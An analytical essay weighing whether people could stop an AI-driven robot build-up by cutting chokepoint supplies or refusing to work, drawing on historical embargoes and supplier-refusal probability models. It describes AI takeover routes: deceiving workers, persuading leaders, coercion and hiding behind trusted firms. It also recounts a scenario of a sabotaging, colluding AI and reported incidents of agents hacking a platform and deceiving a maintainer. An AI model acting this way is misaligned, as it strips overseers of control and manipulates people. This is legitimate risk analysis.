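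### A chipmaker cut in two

Nexperia is a Dutch company that makes simple, cheap chips such as diodes and transistors, which carmakers use in large numbers. Wingtech, a Chinese firm, bought it in 2019. Nexperia made its wafers, the silicon discs that carry the chips, in Hamburg and Manchester. About 70 per cent of its shipments came from a plant in Dongguan, China, which cut the wafers into chips, then packaged and tested them.

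In September 2025 the Dutch government took powers over Nexperia to prevent it from moving operations to China, according to a Reuters report in The Standard (*Nexperia sues Wingtech and its founder, demanding compensation for damages*). China retaliated by banning exports of Nexperia chips packaged in Dongguan, and carmakers ran short. Honda stopped its plant in Celaya, Mexico, in late October and began restarting it in November. The shortage eased after both governments backed down.

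Nexperia stayed divided. Its Dutch headquarters had stopped supplying wafers to Dongguan, so the Chinese arm had none for its packaging lines there. It began looking for other wafers in the last quarter of 2025 and brought in a production process from Chinese manufacturers at the end of March 2026. In July and August it reached risk production, limited output while engineers are still proving the process, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026).

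In the state-run China Daily's *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* (2026), the company's top executive claims mass production in less than 11 months. The more cautious description is probably more accurate, because the company was still moving product lines over in November. By then, ABC Color's *Nexperia China asegura que cadena local de producción de chips abarca todos* (2026) reports, chief executive John Chang was saying that the local supply chain covered the whole process from design to manufacture and that delivery times for some parts had fallen from 12–16 weeks to 4–6. These are all the company's own claims, but they agree on a delay of roughly ten months before new wafers arrived in any quantity.

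The Dutch and Chinese halves of Nexperia were in court in late 2026. The Dutch side wants about $2 billion in damages, partly because the Chinese side built a competing supply chain. Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* reports that Wingtech denies the claims and has refused a plan that would leave it with only a minority stake outside China. Carmakers were short of simple chips again in November, and the Dutch side was "totally oversubscribed", according to CNA's *Chipmakers warn AI demand is creating bottlenecks in automotive supply chain*. Its interim chief executive attributed this to suppliers moving capacity to AI data centres, so the new shortage should not be counted as an effect of the dispute.

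The Nexperia case shows that losing a cheap part can stop a great deal of production, and that one interruption can make later ones less effective. The wafer cut hurt Nexperia's Chinese arm for most of a year, but it also gave that arm a strong reason to build a replacement supply. Once that supply works, another wafer cut will achieve very little.

### Three cuts that producers outlasted

The best-known attempt to stop an economy by cutting off one component is the Allied bombing of Schweinfurt, a town in Bavaria. Plants in and around it made about half of Germany's ball bearings, which every tank, aircraft and truck needed. After the war the US Strategic Bombing Survey, an official inquiry into the bombing's effects, examined the industry's records and questioned German officials. According to its 1945 summary report, a raid by 200 bombers on 17 August 1943 cut production at Schweinfurt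 to 35 per cent of its earlier level by September. A second raid on 14 October also did severe damage, but the Americans lost 62 of 228 bombers and didn't attack the town again for four months.

During the pause, the Germans appointed an official with unlimited priority to requisition workers and materials, and they moved production to other sites. The bombs had damaged buildings much more than machine tools, so repairs went faster than the photographs suggested. Engineers redesigned equipment to use other types of bearing, and factories drew on large stocks. Despite further raids, bearing production had returned to its earlier level by autumn 1944. The survey found no evidence that the attacks had "any measurable effect on essential war production".

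Albert Speer, who ran German armaments production, wrote in his memoirs that continued attacks at the same intensity would have brought it to a standstill after four months. He was estimating the effect of a campaign that never happened, and writing long after the event. But his claim is compatible with the survey's, which covers only the raids the Allies flew. Schweinfurt is good evidence that a few heavy attacks with long gaps between them will fail, but weaker evidence about what sustained attacks on the same target would do.

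The rare-earth dispute of 2010 began after a Chinese fishing boat collided with Japanese coastguard ships near islands that both countries claim. Shipments of rare earths to Japan reportedly stopped for about two months. China denied ordering an embargo, and analysts still disagree about how complete the stoppage was. China had also cut its worldwide export quota for 2010 by about 40 per cent, and some prices rose roughly tenfold by mid-2011.

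Japanese manufacturers ran down their stocks and found ways to use less rare earth in their products. Japan also helped finance Lynas, an Australian mining company, in return for long-term supply. Prices fell steeply from late 2011, and China dropped its quotas in 2015 after losing a case at the World Trade Organization. The political scientist Eugene Gholz, who reviewed the episode for the Council on Foreign Relations in 2014, concluded that market responses had removed most of China's leverage within a few years. His conclusion looks too optimistic after the events of 2025. Most buyers had gone back to the cheapest supplier when prices fell.

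The interruption in neon supply affected production the least. Two Ukrainian companies, Ingas in Mariupol and Cryoin in Odesa, made about half of the world's chip-grade neon and stopped production after Russia invaded in 2022. Prices rose many times over, but no major chipmaker is known to have closed a plant for lack of neon. Chipmakers had stocks, partly because neon prices had already jumped during the 2014 conflict in Ukraine. Chinese producers increased their output, and South Korean firms began making neon. By October 2022 the memory-chip maker SK Hynix was getting about 40 per cent of its neon from within South Korea.

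### Stocks, redesign, other suppliers and smuggling

Producers in all these cases adapted through some mix of four methods. Stocks come first because they work immediately, without any change to the product or any new partner, but they run out. They helped most where buyers had prior warning, as chipmakers did with neon.

Redesign means using less of an input or doing without it. Engineers have to design the new version, make the tools for it and test it, which usually takes months, and the result may be heavier, weaker or less efficient. German designers in 1943 could accept worse bearings because the alternative was no tank, but a carmaker also has to satisfy customers and safety regulators.

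Other suppliers can step in quickly if they already make the same thing and have spare capacity. Neon producers could expand because the air-separation plants already existed. Magnet production takes much longer to expand. MP Materials expects to have 10,000 tons of annual capacity once it finishes two American plants, but the US government has promised to buy the entire output of one of them and guarantee it at least $140 million a year in earnings. Private buyers had known about the risk since 2010 but had not paid for such a plant themselves.

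Smuggling gets existing goods past a restriction, and it works best for goods that are small, valuable and hard to trace, such as rare-earth powder. According to a 2012 Chinese government white paper, foreign customs offices recorded 35 to 59 per cent more rare earths arriving from China in the years 2006 to 2008 than Chinese customs recorded leaving. In 2010, some exporters also got around restrictions legally by using gaps in the rules. Smuggling works much less well for a lithography machine, which is enormous, has a known buyer and needs regular visits from the maker's engineers.

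These measures work better together. Suppose a factory has an eight-week stock of a part when a ban stops legal deliveries. If smugglers still bring in 30 per cent of the usual supply, the factory takes only the other 70 per cent from its stock, which then lasts 8 ÷ 0.7, or about 11 weeks. If engineers also cut the amount needed per product by 40 per cent from the start, the factory needs only 60 per cent of the old amount. Smugglers provide half of that, so the factory takes 30 per cent from its stock, which now lasts 8 ÷ 0.3, or almost 27 weeks. A new supplier providing another 30 per cent would end the shortage, even though the factory would be getting only 60 per cent of its former supply.

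A ban that blocks 70 per cent of a supply cuts output by less than 70 per cent, and may not cut it at all. To work, the ban has to block nearly all of the supply and last longer than the other side needs to adapt.

### Why some cuts held and others leaked

Only the cuts in magnets for Optimus and wafers for Dongguan stopped production. Both products were specific, in Barrot and Sauvagnat's sense, because the user had designed its motors around the magnets or its packaging lines around the wafers. A single authority could also withhold each product. The Chinese government granted or refused each licence for the magnets, and one headquarters controlled the wafer plants. Neither user seems to have had a large stock. Neon and rare-earth oxides are much more standard materials, with many holders and many routes to market, and cuts in their supply raised prices more than they reduced output.

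The resolve of the side cutting off supply mattered at least as much as the product. China's ban on exports of Nexperia's chips was working when China withdrew it. Nobody had found a replacement for the Dongguan plant in those few weeks, and carmakers got their parts back because governments changed their minds. The Allies stopped bombing Schweinfurt because they were losing too many bombers. The side that imposes an interruption loses sales, allies or lives, and several of these interruptions ended when the losses became too great.

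None of the cases shows the loss of one input stopping a whole industry for a year or more. Delays of two to eleven months seem realistic for a specific part from a single source, with the longer delays occurring where someone had to set up new production. That would be enough to spoil a plan that depended on building robots quickly, but not to end robot production permanently unless people also blocked the replacement.

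### Faster design and fewer hands

An AI might adapt faster than the human-run firms and governments in these cases. It could check thousands of alternative parts in a day, and it wouldn't lose weeks to meetings. But a redesign also requires toolmaking and testing. Suppose the nine months needed to fit a different gear to the robot arm consist of three months of design, two of toolmaking and four of testing. An AI that designed ten times as fast would finish in a little over six months. Even with an instant design, toolmaking and testing would take six months. Once the six-week buffer ran out, the line would stand still for about 20 weeks instead of 33.

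An AI might also save time on testing by using simulation or by accepting robots that break more often. Some car industry testing exists to protect passengers, and an AI building machines for its own use could skip it. It would probably do best to stockpile parts before supplies are cut off, and it would have to store less if it could predict more accurately which part would run short.

A shortage of workers would be harder to work around than these interruptions, because in every case the people who adapted were still working. German fitters moved machine tools to new sites, Chinese wafer plants took on Nexperia's orders, and Korean engineers built neon equipment. The earthquake destroyed factories but left most of Japan's skilled workforce able to repair them. If workers refused to serve an AI, it could still use its stockpiles and produce drawings, but it would need people to cut the metal.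 It also could not turn to other suppliers or smugglers without their cooperation, since they are people too.

An AI that operated through an ordinary company or a friendly government would not have this problem, at least while the staff had no reason to object. It could use all four means of adaptation, so past recoveries would be a reasonable guide to how long a supply cut would delay it, or even an overestimate. They are a much poorer guide to a conflict in which most people have stopped cooperating, because nobody in 1943, 2010 or 2025 had to replace a part and the workforce at the same time.

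## Whether people would stop production in time

When China restricted magnet exports in 2025, its government knew whom it was acting against and why. The machinists in the missing-gear example might know neither, because an order for gears looks the same whether the robots will serve a car company or a misaligned AI.

People can stop production at will only if four conditions hold. Someone has to notice the danger while stopping would still help. The people who would act need the authority to stop a step in the supply chain, and they have to accept the resulting losses. Finally, no one else can be willing and able to supply what is missing. In the embargoes of 2010 and 2025, the first two conditions were clearly met, and the cuts mostly lost their effect because of the losses they caused or because new suppliers stepped in. With an AI, all four conditions are uncertain.

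### Noticing the danger

Heninger's point that practice is easier to detect than deception applies to running a power grid as well as to making chips. Researchers cannot yet reliably read an AI's goals from the billions of numbers that encode them, and a deceptive system could give the same answers as an honest one, but a chip plant or a power station is hard to hide. The AI could hardly skip the practice, even with good robot hands. AI Impacts points out that most people have capable hands and still find particular skills hard to learn.

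The argument is persuasive for an AI that builds things on its own initiative, but much less so for one doing work that people gave it. If a chipmaker puts an AI in charge of its plant, or an electricity company has one maintain its grid, the AI practices openly and the company is pleased with its progress. Heninger thought that asking an AI to test whether it could recreate itself would be obviously dangerous, but companies could ask for each of the necessary skills separately without anyone making that request.

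AI 2027, a fictional scenario that a group of forecasters published in 2025, describes such a case. OpenBrain, an American company, finds signs that its model, Agent-4, is working against it. The model gets better at some safety research when researchers add random noise to it, as if the noise were disrupting deliberate sabotage. Probes of its internal activity also suggest that it is thinking about deception and takeover, but such probes give false alarms. A whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the New York Times. A committee of company and government representatives then votes 6–4 to keep using the model, because the evidence is inconclusive and a Chinese rival is only two months behind.

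Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to it. At the end of 2027 people could probably still "pull the plug" on Agent-5, so Agent-5 avoids an open coup and makes itself useful to officials. In 2028 the American and Chinese militaries each hear from their own AI that the other side is building terrifying weapons. Both countries set up special economic zones where an AI plans production and the government waives the usual rules. Investors put in trillions of dollars, and people who have lost their jobs come for the high pay. Most of the new capacity goes into building more capacity, and by the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month.

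At 3 kilograms of magnets per robot, the zones would need 36,000 tonnes of magnets a year. Nobody could overlook factories on that scale. In the story, people see the build-up and let it continue because they ordered it.

The result of the vote is invented, and the scenario has a second ending in which people slow down and stay in control, so it is not evidence that events would go this way. But it does expose a gap in the detection argument. People can easily see that a robot factory exists, but whether its robots will one day serve people or an AI depends on the AI's goals, which Heninger agrees are hard to check.

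There might also be no plot to detect. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control even if no AI tried to seize it, because companies and governments would hand tasks to AI one after another for ordinary commercial and political reasons. Each decision would look sensible to those who made it, and no single event would warn people that they were losing control.

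### Authority over a step

Someone who notices the danger also needs the power to act on it. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains when a state has that power over a network that extends beyond its borders. These networks consist of nodes, such as banks or computers, and ties that carry money, information or goods between them. Some nodes become hubs with far more ties than the rest, partly because newcomers prefer to connect to the node that most others already use. Businesses build these centralised networks to save money, and governments later find they can use them to pressure other countries.

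A state that controls a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, and can also shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. To do either, the state needs jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions that let it give the necessary orders.

Banking and the internet show why a government needs both jurisdiction over a network's hubs and domestic institutions that can make those hubs exclude a country. Banks arrange international transfers through SWIFT, a messaging service based in Belgium. In 2012 the United States and Europe forced SWIFT to cut off Iranian banks, according to Lawfare. The United States also has jurisdiction over major internet hubs and can collect information from them, but Farrell and Newman find that it lacks the domestic institutions to make those hubs exclude another country.

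The Dutch government meets both requirements for EUV machines, since ASML is a Dutch company and the Netherlands has a working system of export licences. In 2019, after American lobbying, it declined to renew ASML's licence to ship one of the machines to China. China's government has similar power over magnets. Its licensing system can also help officials notice a problem, because they learn from applications who is buying and for what purpose. Bearings and neon are poor candidates under Farrell and Newman's account, which excludes commodities that have many suppliers and need no shared infrastructure.

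Farrell and Newman's detailed cases are about finance and the internet, and they have only anecdotal evidence for supply chains. A physical hub may be easier to bypass. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, whose work they criticise, expected imbalances in global networks to shrink as other countries filled the gaps. Farrell and Newman reply that established networks are hard to change in the short to medium term. Nexperia's Chinese arm took only about ten months to switch to other wafer suppliers, because other manufacturers already knew how to make simple wafers. Only ASML makes EUV machines, so replacing that supply would take much longer.

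Controlling a supply-chain hub gives a government power over outsiders. That control is much less useful for stopping production when the robot factories are at home and the government wants them, as in AI 2027. An AI that had won the government's trust could even advise officials to withhold magnets or chips from any country that tried to stop the build-up.

Workers can stop without official permission, but their employer may replace them and a government may order them back. The government would need willing police or soldiers to enforce that order. Kulveit and colleagues note that security forces have always been able to refuse, but expect AI to weaken this check by automating policing and defence. They also expect AI to weaken strikes by giving employers an alternative to human labour. Machinists whose jobs no machine can yet do should keep their bargaining power longer than office workers.

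### The cost of stopping

Suppose a food distributor lets an AI schedule its lorries. The AI saves fuel, the company takes on more customers, and after a few years the human dispatchers have left. By then the routes are too complicated for a newcomer to plan by hand. The managers still have the right to switch the system off, but shops would run short of food within days if they did.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe how an organisation can keep its legal authority and physical access to a system and still be unable to intervene, because it has no workable alternative. They suggest keeping independent backup systems and human experts, and testing the switch to them in advance. But Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and workers to stop investing in a skill as soon as they think a machine will take it over. If they are right, the human backup would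 start to disappear before the machine was ready.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares a society's reliance on AI to its reliance on the power grid, which nobody can shut off without immense harm. If an AI balanced supply and demand on the grid, engineers would need to run the grid by hand while the AI was off, and they might no longer know how. A government that removed AI from its armed forces would be weaker than any rival that kept it. These arguments describe mechanisms, and none of the three works estimates the financial losses or deaths a shutdown would cause.

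Stopping robot production should be much less disruptive than switching off AI. If the machinists who make robot gears walk out, the AI can keep scheduling lorries and balancing the grid. The immediate losses fall on the gear firm, the robot maker and their staff. People could therefore limit an AI's physical power without giving up the services they rely on, at least while robots do little essential work.

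That advantage shrinks as robots spread. Robotic hands wear out so quickly that if power stations depended on robots, a lack of spares could threaten the electricity supply within months. Stopping production is least disruptive while there are few robots, but that is also when it is hardest to prove that they are dangerous.

Whether a country halts production may depend on what it expects other countries to do. Suppose a halt would cost the country $50 billion, and an official thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that the build-up will end in an AI takeover, and values the harm at $10 trillion. If a halt were certain to prevent the takeover, it would be worth 2 per cent of $10 trillion, or $200 billion, four times what it costs. But if other countries are likely to carry on, and the halt has only a one-in-ten chance of preventing the takeover, it is worth $20 billion. That is less than it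 costs, so the official would let production continue despite being just as worried about a takeover.

An official who valued humanity's future much more highly would still stop production. But Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in a race would accept a risk of 10 per cent or more of losing control, because they would think falling behind a rival was worse.

### Those who carry on

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that countries would all halt AI development voluntarily. A typical proposal calls for a pause once tests find that an AI can hack computers or operate on its own, but these are abilities that militaries want. Without a way to check, each country would also suspect the others of continuing in secret. Kulveit and colleagues expect similar pressure on companies, since those that insist on close human oversight would lose business to those that don't. Sienicki and Sienicki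 agree that competitors may each act reasonably and still leave the group less safe, but they note that legal liability, coordination and the rewards for reliable products can all change the incentives.

How quickly competitors could replace a supplier that stops production also depends on the part. Rival robot makers would gladly take each other's customers, but no other company could fill ASML's orders. The objection that rivals would undercut a company that stops is therefore weaker at a true chokepoint than in AI development, where a rival may be only months behind.

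Hendrycks and colleagues also describe a situation in which one frightened country would be enough to stop a dangerous AI project. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and believe it already describes relations between the leading AI powers. A state that tries to dominate the world through AI, or risks losing control of it, must expect rivals to sabotage the project, with methods ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Any rival could do this without the others' agreement.

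The threat of attack would solve the problem of undercutting, because other countries would forcibly stop one that carried on. But the theory is mainly about large data centres, which are few and hard to hide, whereas robot makers and their suppliers are spread over many sites. An attack could also start a war, so the attacker might be deterred too. The theory also assumes that the two sides remain rivals. In AI 2027, the American and Chinese AIs secretly agree to support each other against humans, while each country's leaders still think their own AI is protecting them from the other country.

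### Ten chances to stop

People can halt production by stopping just one essential step, which seems to give them a large advantage. Suppose there are ten essential steps, each with one supplier, and each supplier has a 10 per cent chance of stopping in time. For example, a supplier might have a 50 per cent chance of noticing the danger, a 50 per cent chance of then having the authority to stop, and a 40 per cent chance of then accepting the losses (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1). If the suppliers decide independently, the chance that all ten carry on is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, so the chance that production halts is about 65 per cent.

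Now give each step three suppliers, any one of which could meet the whole demand. All three must stop to block the step, and the chance of that is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. Across ten steps, the probability that production halts falls to about 1 per cent. In general, for n steps with k suppliers each, and a probability p that any one supplier stops, the chance of a halt is

P = 1 − (1 − pᵏ)ⁿ.

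To get back to 65 per cent with three suppliers per step, each supplier would need a 46 per cent chance of stopping instead of 10 per cent.

Real supply chains include both steps with a single supplier and steps with several. If two of the ten steps have a single supplier and the other eight have three, the chance of a halt is about 20 per cent, and the two chokepoints account for nearly all of it. So listing hundreds of ordinary parts that a robot also needs adds very little to the argument.

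The assumption that suppliers decide independently is the weakest part of the model. Suppliers read the same news and obey the same governments, so their decisions are probably correlated. In the extreme case, there is a 10 per cent chance of a general alarm that makes every supplier stop, and otherwise none of them stop. Each supplier still has a 10 per cent chance of stopping, but the chance of a halt is now 10 per cent however many suppliers there are.

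A milder version is more realistic. Suppose again that there is a 10 per cent chance of a general alarm. Each supplier has a 70 per cent chance of stopping if the alarm happens and about a 3 per cent chance if it doesn't. The overall chance that any given supplier stops is still 10 per cent.

| How suppliers decide | Chance of a halt, one supplier per step | Chance of a halt, three suppliers per step |
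|---|---|---|
| Independently | 65% | 1% |
| Partly in response to a shared alarm | 36% | 10% |
| All together or not at all | 10% | 10% |

When suppliers' decisions to refuse are correlated, refusals happen together more often. This makes a halt less likely where one refusal would be enough, because most of the refusals are redundant, but more likely where several suppliers must refuse at once. Anyone relying on true chokepoints should therefore want many people to judge the danger independently. Where a part has several makers, the makers need a shared warning or a government that can order them all to stop.

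An AI could also cause the correlation. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that seemingly separate safeguards may fail together if they rely on the same institutions or sources of information. If all ten suppliers asked the same AI whether there was anything to worry about, their ten chances to stop production would provide little more protection than one.

Competition has the opposite effect, because when one maker of a part stops, the price rises and the others earn more by carrying on. In the three-supplier case, the chance of a halt could therefore be even lower than 1 per cent. The model also leaves out how long a halt lasts, so a one-day halt counts as a success. The chance of a halt that outlasted the buffer stocks and the search for a replacement would be lower than any figure in the table.

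### The pauses of 2026

AI developers paused some of their own work in 2026. In an attack from 11 to 13 July, a group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Its competitor Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

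These pauses show that companies will accept some losses after a visible incident, even with rivals close behind. But each company stopped its own software work, which it could restart quickly, and none of the pauses closed a chip plant or a robot factory. The pauses also came after the incident, which investigators could trace to particular agents. Anyone who wanted to halt robot production before a takeover would probably have weaker evidence and would be asking other people to give up their income.

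In February, Anthropic dropped a pledge to halt development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In late September, President Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported. A company that refused to supply robot makers that autumn could not have counted on the federal government to make its competitors refuse too.

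## AI systems that get people to work for them

A strike at the gear works stops robot production only while the machinists stay out. If someone offers them double wages and enough of them go back, production resumes even though machines still can't do the work. The "No way round" premise therefore requires both that there are jobs machines can't do and that the people in those jobs refuse to work, and keep refusing while an AI tries to change their minds.

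An AI could pay people, deceive them about what they are working on, persuade them to help, or force them. Employers and governments have often combined these methods, and an AI could too. The methods differ in how many people the AI would have to deal with directly and in how they fail.

### Pay

Paid workers don't have to like the AI or even know that it exists. The AI needs money, a company or account to spend it through, and a way to check the work. If it placed a large enough order with a gear firm, the firm's managers would hire the machinists, and only a handful of people would deal with the customer.

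Since February 2026, AI agents have been able to hire people directly through the website RentAHuman. An agent searches profiles by skill, place and price, posts a task, and pays once the person has done it. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reports that more than 776,000 people have signed up, by the platform's own count. The agents usually act for a company or a developer, so most of the jobs still have a human employer behind them.

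*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) covers the site's 303 public listings, collected on 20 February. Requesters had posted 99 of them through software channels, which suggests automation but does not prove that an AI was acting alone. The median pay was $25 per worker. The listings had drawn 50,953 applications, but only 37 listings were marked as completed, and 35 of those showed no worker hired.

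A later audit, YeckehZaare's *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (2026), found that the market was still thin. Its snapshot from 31 May contained 779 genuine tasks, nearly half of which required physical action. Only 72 were labelled as requested by an agent or bot, and those came from 20 display names. Requesters had already cancelled 404 of the 779 tasks, and two rival sites were almost empty. About 37 per cent of the tasks required a photograph as proof that the work was done, which a distant employer can't check in person.

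Workers also report poor results. A WIRED reporter who offered his labor at $5 an hour earned nothing in two days, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. When he hesitated over a $110 flower delivery, an agent sent him ten messages in 24 hours. Futurism's *Liberation Day* (2026) describes a man who returned a lobster to the sea for a bot and complained that he had not received his $270 payment. The bot's human handlers said they had sent it.

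Many people will apply to run an errand for a stranger who may be an AI. This is weak evidence about whether an AI could get people to do industrial work, which requires trained teams to work together for years. But an AI with money would have little reason to hire people one errand at a time when it could buy from ordinary firms, which already have staff, tools and routines.

A government can stop an AI from paying people for work by freezing its accounts or banning the transactions. Workers who learn what they are building may also leave, or ask for more than the AI can afford. After a takeover, wages would motivate people only if there were still things to buy, so the AI would have to keep farms, shops and banks running as well as robot factories. This would add to the AI's work, but it would also give billions of people an ordinary reason to keep doing their jobs.

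### Deception

People who would refuse to help an AI take over might still do one harmless-looking part of the job. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed about 125,000 people at its peak in 1944, and most of them did not know what they were making. The project succeeded partly because they trusted their employer and wanted to win a war. An AI working through a respectable company could rely on the same kind of trust.

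Mehta and Deshkumar point out that workers on RentAHuman see a description of the task but not its purpose. The workers also could not tell whether a person or an AI agent was hiring them, because the site's data labelled 300 of the 303 requesters as human, including all 99 that had used software channels. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal paper, argues that AI agents could commit physical crimes through people hired in this way.

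A secret becomes much harder to keep as more people are involved. Suppose each person has a 1 per cent chance of working out the plan and reporting it, independently of the others. With 20 people, the chance that nobody reports it is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 per cent. With 1,000 people, it is about one in 23,000. The physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall passed Manhattan Project secrets to the Soviet Union, and a chip industry built for a secret purpose would probably leak as well. There would be much less to hide if everyone believed the industry was serving ordinary customers, because the only secret would be what the AI will do with the chips.

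In July 2026 an AI agent tried to deceive a real person during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. The institute ran a cyber-security exercise 122 times with seven models, giving them internet access and turning off the developers' misuse filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions.

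In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. Nobody had instructed it to deceive anyone. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

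The test had unusual conditions, and AISI cannot yet say how far the agent believed it was in a fictional exercise. The institute adds that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. The maintainer also had an advantage that most industrial workers lack, because reviewing changes was part of the job and the code itself contained evidence of bad intent. A machinist inspecting a drawing of a gear would find no such evidence.

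### Persuasion

Persuasion requires people's attention, and it may require them to act against what they previously thought was right. The best evidence on how well AI persuades people comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

In the first study, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the topics and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and the AI moved it 4.6 points further.

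The AI seems to have won by supplying more information. In the second experiment, its lead over debaters who had practised against it disappeared when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person. True and false claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion, and participants were poor at noticing when their partner had made things up.

The last experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to an AI or a professional fundraiser. The fundraisers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

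These effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the opinion experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, though the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

The participants were online volunteers who heard one side of an argument, and giving away 21 pence is a much smaller act than helping a machine that has seized power. In a real struggle, friends, unions and governments would argue against the AI. But an AI trying to keep factories open would often be asking for less than the fundraisers were, because most people already go to work without being persuaded, and organising a strike takes effort and courage. The AI would only have to make enough workers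 doubt that a strike was necessary. It could also talk to them every day, which might make up for the fading of the persuasive effect, although the experiments did not test that.

An AI may not need to reach every worker. If it convinced a president, a few ministers and the heads of the main suppliers, their orders would reach everyone else through chains of command that people already obey. This would fail if those leaders lost office or if subordinates decided they should refuse an order.

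### Coercion

To force people to work, an AI needs a way to hurt them and a way to know who is disobeying. It could threaten to expose individuals' secrets, but it could not hold a chip plant at gunpoint without people or robots to carry the guns. An AI without a robot army would therefore first have to win over police, soldiers or guards by one of the other routes. It would need some willing helpers, though possibly far fewer than the number of people forced to work.

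Germany's war economy shows how much forced workers can produce. In August 1944 about 7.6 million foreign civilians and prisoners of war were working there, roughly a quarter of the workforce, according to Ulrich Herbert's *Hitler's Foreign Workers*. Most had been forced to come. Some forced workers did highly technical work. In the underground Mittelwerk factory, concentration-camp prisoners assembled the V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile. About 60,000 prisoners passed through the camp complex that supplied the factory, and about 20,000 of them died.

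The SS hanged prisoners for suspected sabotage, and the factory still produced more than 5,000 V-2 rockets. Many failed in flight, but the design was immature and nobody knows how many failures the prisoners caused. The case only partly rebuts the claim that forced workers could cripple an industry, because the German engineers who designed the rocket and the German foremen who ran the assembly line had most of the know-how and supported the regime.

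The Soviet Union forced experts to work. The police arrested the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev in 1937 and put him in a prison design bureau, where he and other prisoners designed the Tu-2 bomber. He was released in 1941. So captive experts can do high-quality, original work, at least when they hope for release and have their own reasons to want the result. Tupolev was arming his own country against Germany, and an engineer captured by an AI might feel no such loyalty.

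Workers have also hindered an occupier for a while by refusing to work. French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main coal region, in January 1923 to collect unpaid reparations. Miners, railwaymen and officials would not work for them, and coal deliveries collapsed. The occupiers brought in their own railway staff and slowly got some coal moving. The German government paid the strikers with newly printed money, which helped to destroy the currency, and it called off the resistance in September. Workers who refused to work for an AI that controlled the banks or the government might have no such support.

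In *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), the political scientist Peter Liberman compared the occupation of the Ruhr with those of other industrial regions. He concluded that conquerors could extract a great deal from a modern economy if they were ruthless enough to make resistance dangerous. This is evidence against the assumption that complex industries cannot run under duress. However, none of his cases involved an industry as delicate as modern chipmaking, and all the conquerors had their own armies.

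An AI might be better than a human guard at catching sabotage, because it could measure every gear and compare every worker's output. It would have more trouble catching workers who withhold what they know. If an engineer knows why a batch of chips failed and doesn't mention it, there is no sabotaged part to find.

### AI-directed human labour

The errands, donations and rejected code were brief encounters, and none involved an AI managing a workforce. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe how an AI might do this in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they present as a rough research note. They expect AI-directed human labour to be the first of three stages of very rapid industrial growth, before robots take over the physical work.

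In this stage, manual workers wear phones or other devices with cameras and microphones. An AI monitors each person's work and gives specific advice in real time. It also uses the recordings to improve how the whole factory runs, and it coordinates complicated projects by tracking everyone involved and changing the plan when someone falls behind. Davidson and Hadshar think this arrangement will probably arrive before autonomous factories because it requires better AI but not better robots.

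By one estimate, AI direction of human workers could raise physical output about tenfold. Studies of individual firms suggest that the best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average one, and AI advice might bring most people up to that level, for a gain of about two. The top firms are about three times as productive as the average, and AI might help the others catch up by improving their management, for a gain of about three. People who lose office jobs to AI could also move into manual ones, perhaps doubling the manual workforce. Multiplying these gains gives 2 × 3 × 2 = 12, or roughly ten.

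This estimate is probably too high for the near term. Top firms often have better machines as well as better management, and instructions through an earpiece can't supply the machines. The fixed-proportions model also applies here. If a gear factory's grinding machines already run day and night, better-organised machinists can't make ten times as many gears until somebody builds more machines. Forethought also assumes that large numbers of former office workers will be willing and able to do manual work.

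Even a much smaller gain would weaken the argument that workers could check an AI by refusing to work. The first two factors alone would raise output per worker sixfold, so an AI could match today's output with one-sixth of the workers. With only the first factor, it would need half of them.

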